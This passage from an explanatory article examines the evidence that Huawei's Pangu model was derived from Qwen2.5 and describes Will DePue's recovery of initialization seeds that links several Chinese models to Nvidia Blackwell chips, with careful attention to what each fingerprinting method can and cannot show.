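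In the same paper, all 20 comparisons of a base model with a fine-tuned version scored at least 0.997. Pangu scored lower but could still be a copy, because the fine-tuned models had much less further training than the 13 trillion tokens that Huawei reported for Pangu. At Pangu's score, the method can't distinguish a heavily retrained copy from an independent model.

HonestAGI later compared more parts of the two models. *LLM-Fingerprint*, sweetsky123's re-upload of the group's deleted repository, reports similar patterns in their attention biases, normalization weights and activation sizes on sample text. The group argued that so many similarities could not be coincidences. This argument would be more persuasive if the measurements were independent, but similar trends across layers could affect several at once. The re-upload notes that activations commonly grow from layer to layer in models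 of this type. It also mentions messages from people who claimed to work on Pangu and confirmed the accusation, but says the group could not verify them.

Attention biases are a more distinctive feature, since Qwen models used them up to version 2.5 and most other open models had dropped them. But a developer can adopt this design, or reuse the code, without taking any weights. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that Huawei's published code still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei replied that some basic components drew on open-source code, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* also reported. The copyright line is good evidence that Huawei reused code from Qwen, but it is little help in determining where Pangu's weights came from.

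Two other static methods, MDIR and AWM, could provide better evidence. MDIR looks for a transformation that turns one model's weight matrices into the other's, and gives a p-value for the match. Shao and colleagues cite a study of MDIR as also suggesting that a "famous open-source MoE model", presumably Pangu, came from Qwen2.5. AWM compares weight matrices using CKA. In *Who Built This Model?*, AWM scored every independent pair below 0.01 but gave 0.67 to Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same company. This suggests that AWM can still detect inherited weights after upcycling, although the paper classes those two models only as members of the same series. A high AWM score for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B would be much harder to explain as a coincidence than a correlation of 0.927.

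Even a convincing match would not show which model was copied from the other. The claim that Pangu was copied from Qwen also depends on dates, since Alibaba published Qwen2.5 in 2024. Huawei's early checkpoints and training logs could settle the dispute, as Upstage's records helped to do in the Solar case. If the earliest checkpoint contained random weights and later ones developed steadily from it, the upcycling claim would be very hard to defend.

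In response to the dispute, the *modelDNA* tool reports every score alongside the scores of unrelated models, and its strongest verdict is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from X".

### Traces of initialization in Chinese models

In November 2026, Will DePue used the published weights of several Chinese models to investigate how they were created, rather than which models they came from. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes how DePue recovered traces of the models' starting weights and searched for the random seed and hardware that would reproduce them. The same seed can produce different starting weights on different chips, probably because each chip divides random number generation among its cores. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

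Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require a US licence for export to China. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations, so some would match fairly well by luck. The best match from luck alone should be about 8 sigma, or 8 times the typical random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma.

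The correlation between two unrelated lists of a billion numbers typically differs from zero by about 0.00003, so a 49-sigma result would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.0015. A small remaining trace of the starting weights can therefore provide near-certain evidence about the seed, even if training has replaced almost everything else.

A shared seed does not show that one model was derived from another. Two developers who used the same software, seed, layer sizes and type of chip could get the same starting weights without any contact. This is more likely because people often choose simple seeds, such as the 42 and 43 used by Li and colleagues. The trace also does not prove that a developer used the same hardware for the rest of the training, as Unemployment Labs acknowledges.

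The trace can still help with questions of descent, as it does for two of Moonshot's models. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, and DePue suggests that it may be a later checkpoint of K3 with more training. The shared seed is also consistent with a separate training run from the same starting weights. Subtracting those weights from both models and comparing what each learned could distinguish the two possibilities. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights come from an older model that matches Nvidia's earlier Hopper chips, but a small part matches Blackwell. Moonshot may have added a newly initialized component to an existing model, in which case parts of the model have different origins. Moonshot's training records could confirm both explanations.
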